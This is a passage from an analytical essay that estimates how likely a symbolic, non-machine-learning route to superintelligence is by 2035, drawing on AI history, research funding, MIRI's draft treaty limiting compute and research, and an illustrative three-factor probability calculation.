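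Backpropagation is good evidence that capable researchers can overlook a fairly simple idea for years. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that, without hindsight, he would have guessed it would take between five minutes and three days to get from the perceptron to backpropagation.

But finding the idea did not produce capable systems quickly. AlexNet used backpropagation 26 years after the method became widely known, and its success depended on graphics chips, which let its developers train a much larger network in about a week. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, the computing used for the largest training runs then doubled every six months until 2020. Doubling at that rate for eight years gives a 65,000-fold increase.

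The transformer is a better example of a sudden advance. This network design lets every word in a passage draw directly on every other word, and lets specialised chips process the words in parallel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. The same research found that improved algorithms normally cut the requirement to a third each year. The transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress, which is a lot for one idea but far less than a jump to superintelligence would require.

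### Whether a symbolic method could go faster

A new symbolic method would not have to repeat all of this. Neural networks needed fast chips and large collections of data, which took decades to become available but exist now. Researchers can also test a program on thousands of ready-made problems and share a successful one worldwide in a day. A fair comparison with neural networks should therefore start in 2012 or 2017 instead of 1958.

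The transformer is nine years old, and thousands of people and a great deal of money have gone into developing it. If someone published an equally good symbolic idea today, and others developed it just as fast, systems built on it would be about as capable in 2035 as language models are now. To reach superintelligence by then, they would have to improve faster than language models have, and language models have improved faster than any other approach to AI.

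A method without machine learning can bring rapid progress in a narrow field. In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move in Go by playing many partly random games from the resulting position. The basic method needs no training. Go programs had been weak for decades, but by 2012 one of them had beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. This roughly fits the view that AI progress depends on missing insights. However, the best programs soon added patterns learned from human games, and they reached the level of top professionals only when DeepMind combined the search with neural networks. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so programmers could measure the effect of each change by playing more games.

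AI assistance is the best reason to expect a symbolic method to mature faster than earlier ones did. An agent that writes and tests code all day could explore thousands of variants of a promising design. But developers of learning systems can use the same agents. If agents make everyone ten times faster, a symbolic project finishes sooner but doesn't catch up with its rivals. To catch up, it would have to benefit more from agents than its rivals do, which is plausible for writing large rule bases but less so for research in general.

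### People and money

Symbolic projects have far fewer people and much less money than machine learning projects. Cyc is the largest well-documented example, with about 2,000 person-years of work over four decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, who would match that total in about five months. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors.

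The difference in equipment is larger still. Cyc's $200 million averages about $5 million a year, which would buy about 160 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues (about $500,000 for 16). Developers of leading models need thousands of such chips, and a cluster of 10,000 would cost over $300 million, more than all of Cyc. This comparison is a little unfair to symbolic AI, since a program that isn't trained may not need many chips, but even counting only salaries, symbolic projects would still be far behind.

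Researchers who think language models will fail have begun to attract money too, but most of it goes to other kinds of machine learning. Transformer reports that start-ups looking for an alternative mostly work on world models, which learn to predict what will happen next, or on reinforcement learning. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs combines the two. His design compresses camera footage into abstract summaries and learns to predict the next summary rather than every pixel. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

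Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on AlexNet, also thinks progress now depends on new ideas. He told an interviewer that AI is in an "age of research again, just with big computers". The belief that AI is missing something is therefore respectable and well funded, but the people with the funding are mostly looking for better ways for machines to learn.

Low funding doesn't prove that an approach is bad, since neural networks also went through years with almost no funding. But symbolic AI was the dominant approach for about thirty years before its present neglect. There may still be good ideas that nobody has pursued since funding fell, though with few people looking, somebody is less likely to find one by the mid-2030s and even less likely to develop it by then.

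### Why MIRI's draft treaty covers other methods

Some people plan for a surprise breakthrough even though they do not expect it to come from symbolic AI. *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the transformer as a warning. It says that one paper in 2017 made it practical to train useful language models on specialised chips, and that another might make powerful AI trainable on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain before AI systems can build better ones by themselves, and that it could be one or five.

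In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban any training run using more than $10^{24}$ calculations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. Inspectors would find and monitor the world's AI chips to enforce these limits.

Scher and colleagues add limits on research because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on computing useless. A fast gaming card can do perhaps $10^{14}$ suitable calculations per second, so it would need over 300 years to reach the $10^{24}$ limit. If the requirement keeps falling to a third each year, it falls by a factor of

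$$3^9 = 19{,}683$$

in nine years. The same card could then produce an equally capable system in about six days. The trend might not last that long, but the calculation shows why a treaty that only counted chips would become harder to enforce every year.

Limits on computing leave an even bigger gap for methods that don't use machine learning. A system of hand-written rules has no training run, so it uses none of the calculations the limits allow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "would not be robust" if a method other than deep learning succeeded with much less computing.

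The treaty's article on research, Article VIII, therefore covers machine learning and "other artificial intelligence paradigms". Its notes list GOFAI, brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and connectomics (mapping the connections in a brain). But the article restricts only work that would materially advance superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It explicitly permits research on single applications, such as medical diagnosis. MYCIN would be legal, as would most current symbolic AI research. A project like Hyperon, which aims at general intelligence, might be restricted if officials thought it was likely to succeed.

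The draft is slightly inconsistent about when the restrictions would cover other paradigms. The article includes them from the start, while the summary says the restrictions "may eventually expand" to cover them. A new international body would make the decision and could change the definitions as research progressed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later paper on how inspectors might enforce such rules, leaves open which research to restrict.

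A ban would be hardest to enforce against research that doesn't use machine learning. Governments can look for data centres by their power use and interview the few thousand people with experience of building leading models. Scher and colleagues admit that an alternative approach might involve only "a few researchers and commonly available hardware". They would rely on interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblower protections. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a ban would deter most people and cut off academic funding, even if it could not stop everyone.

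A halt on large training runs would probably push some effort toward other methods. The reviewer of the Foom debate similarly argued that the limits on large computing clusters that Yudkowsky supports would predictably draw more attention to better algorithms. Thousands of skilled researchers would need new work, and symbolic AI would be one of the few ambitious subjects still legal, though it could be banned too if it began to look promising. They could also use existing language models to help, because the treaty would let people keep running them. But many would choose to work on permitted applications, where they could earn more and face fewer inspections. No country has tried such a halt, so the size of the shift is a guess.

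Scher and colleagues think a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone, so it makes sense for the treaty to cover symbolic AI even though they think leaving it out probably wouldn't matter.

### An estimate from three factors

No published survey appears to ask researchers how likely superintelligence is without machine learning by any particular date. The AAAI survey came closest, but it asked what share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need. A reader who wants a number has to build one, and the simplest way is to multiply three probabilities:

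$$P = p_{\text{idea}} \times p_{\text{time}} \times p_{\text{first}}$$

The first is the chance that a workable idea exists and somebody finds it by the end of 2035. The second is the chance that, given such an idea, people can develop it into a superintelligence by then. The third is the chance that, given the other two, this superintelligence arrives before one based on machine learning. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any survey or model.

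Lead times can help with the second factor. Suppose the idea is equally likely to turn up at any moment in the next nine years and then takes $L$ years to develop. The chance of finishing in time is

$$\frac{9 - L}{9}$$

if $L$ is less than nine, and zero otherwise. With a lead time of five years, roughly the time between the transformer and ChatGPT, it is 44%. With eight years it is 11%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that five years are enough, a 10% chance that it takes eight, and a 70% chance that it takes longer than nine. The combined chance is $0.2 \times 0.44 + 0.1 \times 0.11$, or about 10%. If somebody already had the idea today, both of the shorter lead times would fit and the chance would be 30%.

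Multiplying the middle values of 20% for the idea, 10% for the time and 50% for arriving first gives 1%. The table shows how this product changes when one factor varies and the other two stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Range of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a workable idea | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| It matures by the end of 2035 | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0.1% to 4% |
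| It arrives before learning systems | 30% | 50% | 70% | 0.6% to 1.4% |

The result is 0.015% with all three factors at their low values and 14% with all three at their high values. Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor that matters most is the one with the widest range of reasonable values relative to its size, which here is the time to mature. For its high value of 40% to be right, either most new ideas must develop about as fast as the transformer did, or somebody must already have the right idea. The ideas must also lead all the way to superintelligence, which the transformer has not done.

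Readers could reasonably choose a different range for the first factor, the chance of a workable hand-written design. Someone who accepts Polanyi's argument that much of what people know can't be put into words might set it at one in a thousand, and the other factors would then hardly matter. The number would be higher for a reader who allows a hand-designed system to learn once it is running, because its designers would have to write down much less.

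The third factor is needed only if the symbolic system must be the first superintelligence. Without it, the middle estimate doubles to 2%. But some of the extra percentage point comes from cases in which machine learning has already produced a superintelligence, which might have designed the symbolic one.

The second and third factors also tend to move in opposite directions, which lowers the estimate. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, good coding agents raise the chance that the symbolic idea matures in time to 15%, but learning systems are so close to superintelligence that the symbolic idea has only a 20% chance of arriving first. If progress is slow, the chance of maturing is 5% and the chance of arriving first is 80%. The averages are still 10% and 50%, but the product is 3% in the fast case and 4% in the slow case, which average 3.5% instead of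 5%. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an idea gives 0.7% instead of 1%.
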